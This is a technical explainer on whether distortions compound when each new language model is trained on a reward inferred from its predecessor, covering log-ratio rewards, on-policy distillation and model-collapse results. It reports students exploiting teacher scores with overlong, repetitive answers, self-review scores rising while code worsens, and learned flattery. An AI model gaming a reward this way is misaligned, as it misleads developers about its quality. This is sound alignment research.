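# Training a new AI model on a reward inferred from an earlier one: do distortions compound?

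## How a reward can be inferred from one model and used to train the next

Developers train large language models in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour, such as whether it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests and admits what it does not know. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a scoring function gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward usually comes from human judgements or from a program that checks answers.

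A reward can also come from another model. A developer with a finished, well-behaved model can infer the reward that seems to explain its behaviour, then train a new model on that reward. The older model is the teacher, the new one is the successor, and one round of inferring a reward and training on it is a generation. The successor can become the next teacher, so later rewards are inferred from models that were themselves trained on inferred rewards. A distortion is any difference between the inferred reward and what the developers wanted. It is an open question whether distortions grow, shrink or stay the same over successive generations.

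### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) explains that text generation has every part of a standard reinforcement learning problem except the reward. The environment does not return a number for how helpful an answer is.

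The standard remedy is a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. People find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one, so developers collect preference comparisons and fit the reward model to them. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When the two scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both leaves the chances the same. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

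A reward model is an imperfect stand-in, and a policy that pushes it too far can raise its score while real quality falls, which is overoptimisation. Developers therefore charge the policy for straying. Take a reference model π_ref, usually the checkpoint before reward training, and a reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. The trained policy π should maximise the average, over its own answers, of

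r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The average of the log term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more, and β sets how strongly the reward penalizes it. The anchor is the model that this penalty keeps the policy close to. In ordinary training the anchor and the reference model are the same checkpoint, though they need not be.

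This objective has an exact solution:

π_T(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. We can check the solution by rearranging it as r = β · log(π_T/π_ref) + β · log Z(x) and substituting that into the objective. The reference terms cancel, leaving β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π_T). Training cannot change Z(x), and the KL term is zero only when π equals π_T, so no policy does better than π_T.

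### Reading the reward back

The same equation also runs backwards. Taking logarithms gives

log( π_T(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x, y) / β − log Z(x)

The left side needs only two models' probabilities, and the right side is the reward that trained the teacher, up to an unknown positive scale and a constant for each prompt. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the identity to infer the reward from those probabilities. Direct Preference Optimization, a common training method, uses it in the other direction, to fit a policy to preferences without a separate reward model. The constant doesn't affect training, which compares answers to the same prompt. The unknown scale is more of a problem, because the successor's developers have to choose how strongly to optimize the reward without knowing how strongly the teacher's developers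 did.

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to combine two painkillers, and only two answers are possible. Answer A asks which painkillers and warns that some combinations are dangerous. Answer B says yes. The figures are invented:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's probability | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Log-ratio | +0.69 | −0.29 |
| Log of the teacher's probability alone | −0.92 | −0.51 |

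The teacher still gives the worse answer more often, but its training moved it towards A, so the log-ratio is 0.98 higher for A. The same two checkpoints could have come from a reward gap of 0.98 with β = 1 or a gap of 0.098 with β = 0.1. A successor that starts at 50% for each answer drops to 40% for A if it is trained to match the teacher. It rises to 73% if it is instead trained on the log-ratio, with a KL penalty of equal weight anchored at its own starting point.

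Real teachers do not satisfy the identity exactly, because training runs stop before the optimum and most combine several rewards. But *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the log-ratio is usable even when the teacher was not trained from the reference model and the two differ in size. It is then the reward for which the teacher's behaviour would be optimal, whatever produced that behaviour. The log-ratio therefore describes what the teacher does exactly, but it captures what the developers wanted only as well as the teacher does.

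### Ways to infer a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers from an agent's behaviour which reward the agent appears to maximise. The field began with robots and human demonstrators. Sun and van der Schaar distinguish IRL from imitation, which copies the behaviour directly. IRL produces a reward, and maximising that reward should then reproduce the behaviour. More than one reward can explain the same behaviour, so every method adds its own assumptions.

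A developer who has only the teacher's text can infer a reward by training a classifier to tell the teacher's answers from a weaker model's. The reward is based on D, the classifier's confidence that an answer came from the teacher, and Sun and van der Schaar give it as log D − log(1 − D). For a perfect classifier, this equals the log-ratio between the two models' probabilities, so the developer can obtain that ratio without access to either model's probabilities.

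Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) tried a version of this in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. Although the title refers to humans, the demonstrations came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which wrote separate answers for adults and for children. The classifier received only eight measured features of each answer, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length, and log D served as the reward for a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B. Plain fine-tuning on 4,000 demonstrations produced a model that an AI judge preferred to the original in 79.0% of decided comparisons. Adding reward training raised this to 85.8%, so the inferred reward captured something that fine-tuning had missed, at least according to one judge and over one generation. Wiliński and colleagues also describe earlier work close to the step at issue here, in which Joselowitz and colleagues (2024) recovered rewards from already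 aligned language models and fine-tuned other models on them.

A developer who has the weights of both the teacher and the checkpoint it was trained from can compute the log-ratio directly. Feng and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and used the log-ratio between the two versions to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model initially scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with the teacher's 51.3%. Its score fell to roughly 50% when it was trained to match the teacher, but rose to 63.1% when it was trained on the log-ratio instead. As in the painkiller example, a teacher can be a poor model to copy even if it has moved in a useful direction.

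A reward can also be inferred from a single model. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) treats the log of the teacher's probability for each token as the reward for that token, and adds a bonus that keeps the successor's choices varied. Because the method doesn't use a reference model, the reward reflects all of the teacher's tendencies, including those it had before any reward training.

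### On-policy distillation

Distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's predictions. In the older form, the student learns from text the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them token by token (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*). Training then makes a token more probable if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and less probable if the teacher assigns it a lower one.

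The reason for the change is that a student trained only on the teacher's texts never practises recovering from its own mistakes. An early mistake leads it into text unlike anything in its training, where it makes another. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the answer's length. Correcting the student's own attempts can reduce this to growth in proportion to length. This compounding happens within one answer and has no bearing on whether errors accumulate from one generation of models to the next.

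Yang and colleagues showed that on-policy distillation is a form of training on an inferred reward. The student maximises the average of log π_T − log π. Subtracting log π_ref from both parts changes nothing:

log π_T − log π = log( π_T / π_ref ) − log( π / π_ref )

The first part on the right is the log-ratio reward, and the second averages to the KL penalty. The two have equal weight, so the reference model cancels and can be any model. When the weight on the reward, the reward scale λ, is 1, the optimum is the teacher itself. Any other value breaks the cancellation, and above 1 the student goes beyond the teacher. This equivalence makes results on distillation relevant to whether distortions compound, but it also limits their relevance, because at a scale of 1 a developer can run the whole procedure without treating anything as a reward.

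### Why developers do it, and how widely

The most obvious reason to train a model this way is to save compute. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of improving the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint. Reinforcement learning used 17,920 GPU hours and reached 67.6% on AIME 2024, while on-policy distillation used 1,800 GPU hours and reached 74.4%. The comparison leaves out the compute used to make the teacher, but a developer who already has a teacher doesn't need to use that compute again.

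Another reason is that human preference comparisons are expensive and noisy, and collecting them can mean showing private conversations to annotators. If a new model is meant to behave like its predecessor, developers can get the same judgements from the predecessor. They can also reuse the gains from an earlier training run. Feng and colleagues transferred the small model's gains to a 1.7-billion-parameter model in about four hours on eight GPUs, raising its AIME 2024 score from 48.3% to 58.3%. They estimated that direct reinforcement learning would need 32 GPUs for at least a week to achieve a comparable result.

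Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 show that the single step has become routine. Alibaba used it to pass abilities from large models to small ones in Qwen3 and again in Qwen3-VL (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Since then its main use has been to merge specialists. The developer copies one checkpoint several times, trains each copy by reinforcement learning in its own field, and distils them all into one model. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes this pattern as increasingly common at the frontier. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous recipe with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven. In *GLM-5* (2026), the teachers are the model's own checkpoints from earlier training stages, which the developers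 used to recover skills that later stages had eroded.

Developers already use this method for alignment as well as for mathematics and coding. One of the two teachers in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is an "alignment expert" trained for helpfulness, safety and conversational behaviour. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) also lists safety alignment among its specialist fields. It compares the student with the best available teacher on twelve benchmarks, none of which tests safety. The student scored higher on eight, by up to 4.1 points, and lower on four, by up to 6.3.

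These reports show that the step is common, but they contain much less about repeating it from one model to the next. A specialist that has just been through reinforcement learning has received information from outside the models, such as the results of running code, so its student is one step away from that information. The MiMo report comes closest to describing a chain. It proposes returning distilled students to specialist training and then using them to teach the next generation, but a new round of reinforcement learning still separates one distillation from the next. A developer who inferred a reward from each finished model and added nothing else would be using a different and riskier procedure.

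### Asking an older model to grade

Developers also use models as judges, which is easy to confuse with inferring a reward. Song and Zheng distinguish a supervisor that judges a finished response from one that supplies probabilities for each next token. DeepSeek-V4's developers used both. For tasks without a checkable answer, they wrote rubrics, had the model grade responses against them, and trained its grading by reinforcement learning with a small set of human annotations. The later merging stage used only the specialists' token probabilities, not their judgments of finished responses.

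The distinction matters because a model's verdicts can differ from its habits. A model may mark down flattery whenever a rubric mentions it but still flatter users. A grader trained on its verdicts would penalise flattery, while a reward inferred from its behaviour would encourage it. A model with good habits can also be a careless judge. Evidence about AI graders therefore applies only loosely to inferred rewards.

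### Three sources of distortion

Some distortions are already in the teacher before its reward is inferred. If the original raters overvalued confident answers, the teacher learned to sound confident, and even a perfectly inferred reward will favor confidence. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) notes that a specialist teacher, trained hard in one field, may also have forgotten things in others.

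Inferring the reward adds further errors. A classifier that sees only eight features cannot reward any others. Using a teacher model's token probabilities as the reward causes a subtler problem, because they were not meant to grade text, especially text the teacher would not have written. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that when a student's half-finished proof is wrong, the teacher may favour a fluent continuation of the mistake.

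The rest arises when the successor optimises the reward. It may fall short of the optimum, as MiMo's student did on some benchmarks, or it may find unwanted answers that score well.

Cui and colleagues documented a case in which inference and optimisation both failed. Only 19.6% of the answers their teacher, Qwen3-4B, gave to competition problems were correct, but just 2.1% reached the length limit and none were severely repetitive. Yet when it scored answers from an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter student, it gave the highest scores to overlong and repetitive ones. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers reached the limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Inspecting the teacher's own answers would not have revealed this fault. The experiment covers one generation of small models on mathematics, but a developer who infers a new reward for each generation takes the same risk each time.

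Different sources of distortion behave differently when the process is repeated. If reward inference and optimisation are perfect, the reward scale is 1 and the reference model is the anchor, each successor exactly copies its teacher, so the teacher's flaws pass down the chain unchanged, however long it runs. Distortions can grow or shrink only if at least one of these conditions fails.

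## The case that distortions compound

In practice, each of those conditions fails a little, and people who expect distortions to compound argue that these small failures build up. Each teacher carries the errors of earlier generations, and each round adds more. In a closed loop, which receives no outside evidence such as human labels or real data, nothing distinguishes those errors from what the developers wanted.

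### Model collapse

The main support for this view comes from model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when models learn repeatedly from earlier models' outputs. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe two stages. Early on, a model loses the rare cases in the tails of the original data. Later, its outputs bear little resemblance to that data and often vary much less.

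They trace the process to three sources of error. A finite sample leaves things out, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and the training procedure has biases. Sampling error matters most, and it does damage even without the other two. Suppose a model writes M texts and its successor learns the frequency of each kind of text perfectly. A kind with probability 1/M appears once on average, but about 37% of samples contain none of it. The successor then gives it a probability of zero, so no later generation can bring it back. Such losses continue until only one kind of text is left.

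In one dimension the loss of variety has an exact formula. Take a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean μ and variance σ², draw M numbers from it, and fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood. The new mean is the sample average m, and the new variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from m. Numbers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean:

Σ(xᵢ − m)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − M(m − μ)²

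On average the first sum on the right is Mσ² and the last term is σ², because the average of M numbers has variance σ²/M. Dividing by M gives

expected new variance = (1 − 1/M) · σ²

With M samples per generation, the expected variance after n generations is (1 − 1/M)ⁿ · σ². If M is 100, about 37% of the original variance is left on average after 100 generations. The median chain keeps less, about 13%, because a few chains keep a wide spread and pull up the average.

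Each refit also moves the mean by a random amount. Its expected squared distance from the original mean grows by exactly as much as the expected variance shrinks, reaching 0.63σ² after 100 generations. The last bell curve is therefore narrower than the first and has a different centre.

Dividing by M − 1 instead of M when estimating the variance does not prevent this. It keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability one. The average stays constant only because ever fewer chains have ever larger variances. They also proved that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, showed that this growth comes from the wandering mean, not the lost tails. The difference matters for rewards because a reward that wanders can end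 up anywhere, whereas one that narrows becomes a cruder version of the original.

The damage was milder in language models. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, and trained the next generation on that. Perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text, rose at first on the original test data and then levelled off. Schaeffer and colleagues, working from an earlier version of the results, put the plateau at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity. When each round kept a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. Most outputs drifted towards text to which the first model assigned high probability, but later generations also produced some text that the first model would never have produced.

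Developers also rarely sample from a model without adjusting its outputs. They use beam search, low temperatures and similar settings that favour likely text. *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) points out that this would narrow the outputs of even a perfect model. Larger samples do not correct this bias. If it cuts the variance by a tenth each generation, 35% remains after ten generations. With the 10,000 samples per generation simulated in the paper, sampling error alone would take about 10,000 generations to reduce the variance that much.

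### When a reward selects the outputs

Training on an inferred reward differs from plain copying, because the reward favours some outputs over others. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the effect of repeated selection. In their set-up a model generates K candidates, a user picks one according to the Bradley–Terry model, and the next model trains only on the picks. When K is large, one round has a simple effect:

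p_{t+1}(x) ∝ p_t(x) · exp( r(x) )

Each round multiplies the model's probability of x by the same factor, exp(r(x)), up to normalisation, so after t rounds that probability is proportional to p_0(x) · exp(t · r(x)). This is also the exact solution of KL-penalised reward training with β = 1/t. Ten rounds of gentle selection therefore have the same result as one round of reinforcement learning with a tenth of the KL penalty, although nobody chose to weaken it.

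With the reward gap of 0.98 from the painkiller example, the probability of the better answer rises from 20% to 40% after one round, 64% after two and 97% after five. A distortion compounds the same way. If the reward overvalues flattery by 0.1, one round raises the odds of a flattering answer by 11%, ten rounds multiply them by 2.7, and thirty rounds multiply them by 20.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the reward's average keeps rising while its variance falls to zero, so the model eventually produces only the highest-scoring of the outputs the first model could produce. A small K slows this, because one round can multiply an output's probability by at most K.

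They tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, they generated 50,000 pictures with an image model, selected 2,500 using a classifier's scores, and trained the next model on those. When the score was the probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the outputs collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. In another run, the score was the classifier's confidence, whatever the class. The class proportions still grew steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. An inferred reward will have many accidental correlations like this one between confidence and class.

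Ferbach and colleagues applied one fixed reward in every round, so their setup only partly matches a chain of inferred rewards. A developer who infers a new reward each time may not repeat the same push, because a successor that exactly copies its teacher adds no push of its own.

Bad selection makes the problem worse. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, ran a similar loop in which an attacker corrupted some of the choices. Mixing in a limited amount of real data did not protect the model.

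Even honest feedback can backfire when models with different aims learn from each other, as they might when a developer merges several specialist teachers. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) trained two image models partly on each other's outputs. They used colour formulas to simulate each model's users, one group preferring warm colours and the other cool. Each round used 8,000 images, half real and half curated. Adding 2,000 curated images for the warm model raised its curated share from 50% to 60%. This improved the model's score with its own users when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but lowered the score in a setting where that share was larger.

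The two models stabilized after about 54 rounds. According to the accompanying theory, the damage is at most proportional to the synthetic share of the data, provided that enough real data enters every round. The experiment is therefore evidence that more feedback can make alignment worse, but not that errors grow without limit.

Code models show a much steeper decline. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, retrained four of them on their own programs for five rounds. In each round the model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000, and the next version trained on those for 3,000 steps. Some runs had no filter. Others used a fixed check, either that the program compiled or that it was not too short or repetitive. In the remaining runs the model reviewed its own work and kept a quarter of 20,000 programs, choosing those it rated best or those to which it gave the highest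 probability. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt on HumanEval+, a set of programming exercises, with the better-scoring filter of each type:

| Model | Start | Round 5, no filter | Round 5, fixed check | Round 5, self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
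| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every run in the table lost more than a third of its starting score, and the unfiltered Qwen model lost almost nine-tenths. With self-review, a model's ratings of its own programs could rise while the programs got worse. The paper includes a short proof that if this reaches the point where a model gives equal approval to everything it is likely to write, the filter has no effect.

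Song and colleagues conclude that stable recursive training needs outside verification, but their results support only part of that. On HumanEval+, three of the four models finished with higher scores under self-review than under the fixed checks. On MBPP+, another set of exercises, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no filter. The fixed checks did not test whether a program was correct, which may explain why they did poorly. At round 5 the compile check raised the share of the Qwen model's training programs that ran from 33.4% to 89.8%, yet the model still solved only about a quarter as many problems as at the start. A reward that captures one part of what developers want may likewise do little to protect the rest. Some of the decline may be ordinary overfitting, since 3,000 steps is a lot of training on 5,000 programs.

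### From lost tails to lost values

Some of the values developers consider most important rarely affect what a model does. An assistant may handle 100,000 ordinary requests before one in which it should admit a mistake nobody would have noticed or refuse to hide a safety defect. On the ordinary requests, models with and without these values can behave identically. A reward fitted to behaviour weights evidence by how often it appears, regardless of how much is at stake. These values are therefore in the tails of the data, and if the argument from model collapse is right, they will be lost first.

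Suppose that one of a model's values affects its answers to only one request in 100,000, and a developer infers the reward from 50,000 answers. There is a 61% chance that the sample contains no such request. The sample then gives no direct evidence of the value, and the successor's behaviour in these cases depends on how the rest of its training generalises. If it generalises badly, the developer infers the next reward from a model that no longer has the value. More data from that model will not help, because the value is missing from its behaviour and not just from the sample.

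The problem is worse for agents, models that act over many steps, because their own actions affect which situations they meet. An agent that is good at avoiding emergencies leaves little evidence of how to handle them. For example, one that always backs up files before changing them seldom loses data, so its records contain few examples of what it does after a loss. A successor that copies the backup habit imperfectly will lose data more often, and the reward inferred from those records will contain little about what to do next. Optimising hard for that reward can make this worse by pushing the successor towards unfamiliar cases where the reward is unreliable.

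The argument is still an analogy. The experiments above measured text prediction, pictures and code, and none of them tracked a rarely displayed value from one generation to the next. One result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that a model can keep a behaviour without practising it. They took two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one meant to summarise long articles and the other to paraphrase short texts, and trained each only on the other's kind of input, with no real data. Each copy's scores on its own kind of input barely changed. But summarising is a common skill that the model had already learned thoroughly, which may not be true of a rarely used value.

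### Keeping the old data

Most of these declines depend on throwing the original data away. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared discarding the data with keeping it, using language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters and a collection of simple children's stories. In every round they trained a new model from scratch, then had it write as many stories as the original collection contained. Prediction error rose from round to round when they replaced the old stories with the new ones, but stayed level or fell when they kept all the old stories and added the new ones. Dataset size explained only part of the difference, because performance still declined, though more slowly, when they trained on equally large datasets of purely synthetic stories.

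A model of molecular shapes gave a similar result, but an image model's error rose slowly even with all the data kept, and its generated faces lost minor details such as glasses. Accumulating data can therefore prevent a general collapse while the model still loses some of the tails of the distribution.

For linear regression, the difference has a formula. Let c be the error after one generation. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error after n generations is c · n. If the data accumulates, the error is

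c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds c · π²/6, or about 1.64c. After 100 generations the error is 100c with replacement and still about 1.6c with accumulation. The reason is that the data from generation n makes up only 1/n of the total. Its noise moves the fitted line by 1/n as much, and squaring gives 1/n².

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, studied loops in which a fixed share α of every training set is real. Their upper limit on the error includes a drift term, which after i generations is proportional to

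1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + … + (1 − α)ⁱ⁻¹ = (1 − (1 − α)ⁱ) / α

Each generation adds one unit of drift and carries over a fraction of the previous generation's drift equal to the synthetic share of the training data. With 10% real data, the total never exceeds 10 units. With 1%, it reaches 63 after 100 generations and never exceeds 100. With no real data, it grows by one unit every generation. The result also requires what Fu and colleagues call recursive stability, meaning that changing one example in the original data has little effect on the model's outputs many generations later.

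In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) extend the analysis to networks of models that train on one another's outputs. They calculate how much each model amplifies a small disturbance in its synthetic data. If the amplification factor for the whole network is below one, the disturbance dies out. In the simplest case, a single model that can fit its data exactly, the factor equals the synthetic share of the data. With half real data, each generation halves an old error. With no real data, the factor is one, so old errors stay the same size while new ones keep arriving, and errors can accumulate even if nothing amplifies them.

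A developer can apply the same remedy to inferred rewards by also training each successor on the original human comparisons, or on rewards inferred from all the earlier models, not just the latest. Even the first model's outputs may be enough. Ferbach and colleagues proved that mixing them into the training data keeps every later model within a fixed KL divergence of the first, provided the selected outputs have a small enough weight. When they used two real pictures for every selected one, the class proportions stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose before levelling off. Old datasets and checkpoints are cheap to store, so developers have little reason to discard them.

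But this remedy works much better on noise than on bias. In the regression example, errors that are independent from one generation to the next partly cancel, which is why the total has a ceiling. If every generation instead adds the same error b, accumulation gives

b · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

This sum has no ceiling, although it grows slowly. After 100 generations it is about 5b, compared with 100b under replacement.

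Old data can also lose its influence. In an experiment by Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues, the latest model rewrote all the earlier text at every stage, and the researchers then added one new batch of human text. The human share fell from 100% to about 15% over six stages, and the researchers could not reliably observe collapse in runs with fewer stages. Their remedy, ignoring tokens that the model already predicted with high confidence, let models tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data but delayed the decline without removing its cause. Human preference data has a similar weakness, because comparisons of an old model's answers contain little information about tasks that only newer models can do.

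### Where the analogy breaks down

A log-ratio reward avoids sampling error, the main cause of model collapse, if the developer has both the teacher and the reference model. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a probability of one in a million and the reference model gives it one in a hundred million. The developer can calculate the log-ratio exactly (it is about 4.6), even though a sample of 50,000 answers from the teacher would almost certainly not include that answer. If the developer has only the teacher's text and has to train a classifier on it, the reward is fully subject to sampling error again.

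However, the exactness covers only the text that the developer scores, which in on-policy distillation is the text the successor writes. If the successor gives the right answer to a difficult prompt once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of eight attempts will include that answer less than 1% of the time. Comparing the models' probabilities for every possible next token, and not just for the token written, helps at the point where the right answer diverges from the successor's, but it gives no direct guidance on the rest of the right answer.

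Developers also choose the prompts. In Shumailov and colleagues' mathematical models, each generation's data comes entirely from the one before, but a developer can include 1,000 requests to hide a safety defect in every round, however rare such requests are in real use. The OPT-125m experiment had a little of this protection, since every generation continued passages from the original articles, and its losses levelled off. Choosing prompts removes much of the threat to values that developers can name and test. It helps less with values that nobody thought to include, or with long tasks in which the agent's own actions create the situation.

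A successor may also start from a freshly pretrained base instead of its teacher's weights. New weights alone do not prevent decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues started from scratch in every round, but the errors were in the data, so their models still declined when generated stories replaced the original ones. However, their later models learned only from generated stories, whereas a new base has usually trained on vast amounts of human text. Where the inferred reward gives no guidance, the successor falls back on what it learned from that text. This protects grammar, knowledge and variety, and limits how far a neglected behaviour can drift. It may not restore a lost value, because human text contains plenty of flattery and concealment, and pretraining does not reliably produce the behaviour developers want, which is why they add reward training.

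These differences weaken the argument from random loss more than the argument from bias. When old errors persist, independent errors of equal size grow with the square root of the number of generations, while errors in a constant direction grow in proportion to it. After 25 generations, the total error is typically 5 times that of one generation if the errors are independent, and 25 times if they share a direction. Developers are also likely to run far fewer generations than the theory considers, and in the bell-curve example ten refits with 100 samples each remove only 10% of the variance. The code models lost much more than that in five rounds, which is hard to explain by random sampling alone. The more serious risk in a short closed loop is an error repeated in every round, such as a classifier always omitting the same feature or a reward scale always being slightly too high.

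## The case that repetition is harmless or corrective

An error builds up only if every round adds to it. Some researchers argue that this need not happen, because the process stops changing after one step or because retraining smooths errors away. Others argue that a capable successor can outperform a flawed teacher, or that a roughly aligned model will help developers correct the next one.

### A reward the model already maximises

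Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make the most direct case that repetition is harmless. They infer a reward from a single language model, without a reference model or any further training.

Their method starts from logits, the numbers a language model computes for every possible next token. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The soft Q-function is a close counterpart to logits in reinforcement learning. Q(s, a) is the value of adding token a to the text s, counting all later rewards and a bonus for varied choices, and the softmax of Q is the best policy under that bonus. An existing IRL method fits a Q-function so that its softmax makes the observed behaviour as probable as possible. Ordinary next-token training fits logits by the same criterion, so the logits already solve the IRL problem.

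To get a reward for one token, Li and colleagues subtract the value of the text that the token leads to:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = α · log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Here s′ is the text with the new token added, V is the value of a text before the next choice, and α is the weight on variety. When the rewards are summed over a whole answer, each V(s′) cancels the V(s) of the following token. That leaves α times the log of the answer's probability, plus a constant for the prompt, so an answer scores well if the model was likely to write it. Cui and colleagues also rewarded log-probability, and their student learned to repeat itself.

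This simple reward works surprisingly well. On RM-Bench, where a reward model picks the better of two answers, Li and colleagues extracted a reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that chose correctly 70.2% of the time on average. The best of four reward models trained for the purpose scored 70.1%, and the best alternative that needed no training scored 64.6%. The extracted reward's accuracy varied widely, from 91.2% on safety to 53.2% on code. On comparisons classed as hard, it scored 49.4%, which is no better than guessing.

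They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a reward extracted from that same model. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8, with the largest gain on Minerva (12.1 to 22.8) and the smallest on AIME 2024 (19.0 to 20.4). In one example, the original model drifted into nonsense and Python code partway through an answer, while the trained model gave a clear solution.

The theory predicts this kind of improvement. Let H be the number of tokens in an answer, and let ε be the largest gap between the log-probabilities that the model and an expert would give any token. A model that imitates the expert can fall short by an amount proportional to H²ε, because errors compound within an answer, which is the problem that on-policy distillation reduces. For a model trained on the inferred reward, the limit is proportional to Hε. The errors in the score of a whole answer add up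 to no more than about Hε, so the answer that scores best cannot be much worse than the true best answer.

With 1,000 tokens and an ε of 0.001, the limit falls from 1,000 to 1, ignoring constant factors. A perfect answer is worth at most 1,000 on this scale, so the limit goes from guaranteeing nothing to guaranteeing nearly all of that value.

Li and colleagues also argue briefly that repeating the step would change nothing. They reason that the trained model is already the best policy for the first reward and already maximises the reward inferred from it, so another round of training returns the same model. If they are right, distortions cannot grow after the first generation.

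However, the argument assumes exact optimisation with nothing to preserve variety. Under those conditions, the best policy for a reward based on log-probability always gives the most probable answer to each prompt, so the first round removes all the variety and the second changes nothing. If the bonus for variety keeps its original weight, the first round changes nothing either, which is the fixed point at a reward scale of 1. Real training, including the mathematics experiment, falls between these extremes, where each round moves the model further towards its most probable answers. That experiment used a weak KL penalty and covered only one round.

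The theory also assumes that the expert behaves optimally for the true reward, apart from the preference for variety. So if the people who wrote the training data flattered their readers, the theory treats flattery as part of the true reward, not as an error. ε covers every token in every context, including text the expert would never write. Cui and colleagues' teacher gave its highest scores to that kind of text, so ε can be very large in practice.

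Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on its own reward may reinforce its biases, because it can score false or harmful answers highly when they fit patterns it has already learned. They suggest adding occasional feedback from people or from a rule-based checker. Their result therefore gives a reason to expect that a chain will settle, but not that it will settle on what the developers wanted.

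### Repetition as smoothing

Research on self-distillation suggests that the first few rounds may remove errors. In self-distillation, the student has the same design as its teacher and trains on the same inputs. The student receives no new information, yet it is often more accurate than the teacher. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett explained why in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (2020).

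They studied curve fitting, where the aim is to find the smoothest curve whose average squared error on the training data stays within a fixed tolerance. The data can contain broad patterns, which a smooth curve reproduces easily, and rapid wiggles, which it reproduces only with difficulty. Mathematically, the data split into components, each with a strength d that is larger for the easier patterns. One fit multiplies each component by

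d / (d + c)

where c is a positive number that depends on the tolerance. The next model trains on the shrunken components and shrinks them again. If c stays at 0.1, the following share of each component survives:

| Number of fits | Strong component (d = 1) | Weak component (d = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 50% |
| 2 | 83% | 25% |
| 4 | 68% | 6% |
| 10 | 39% | 0.1% |

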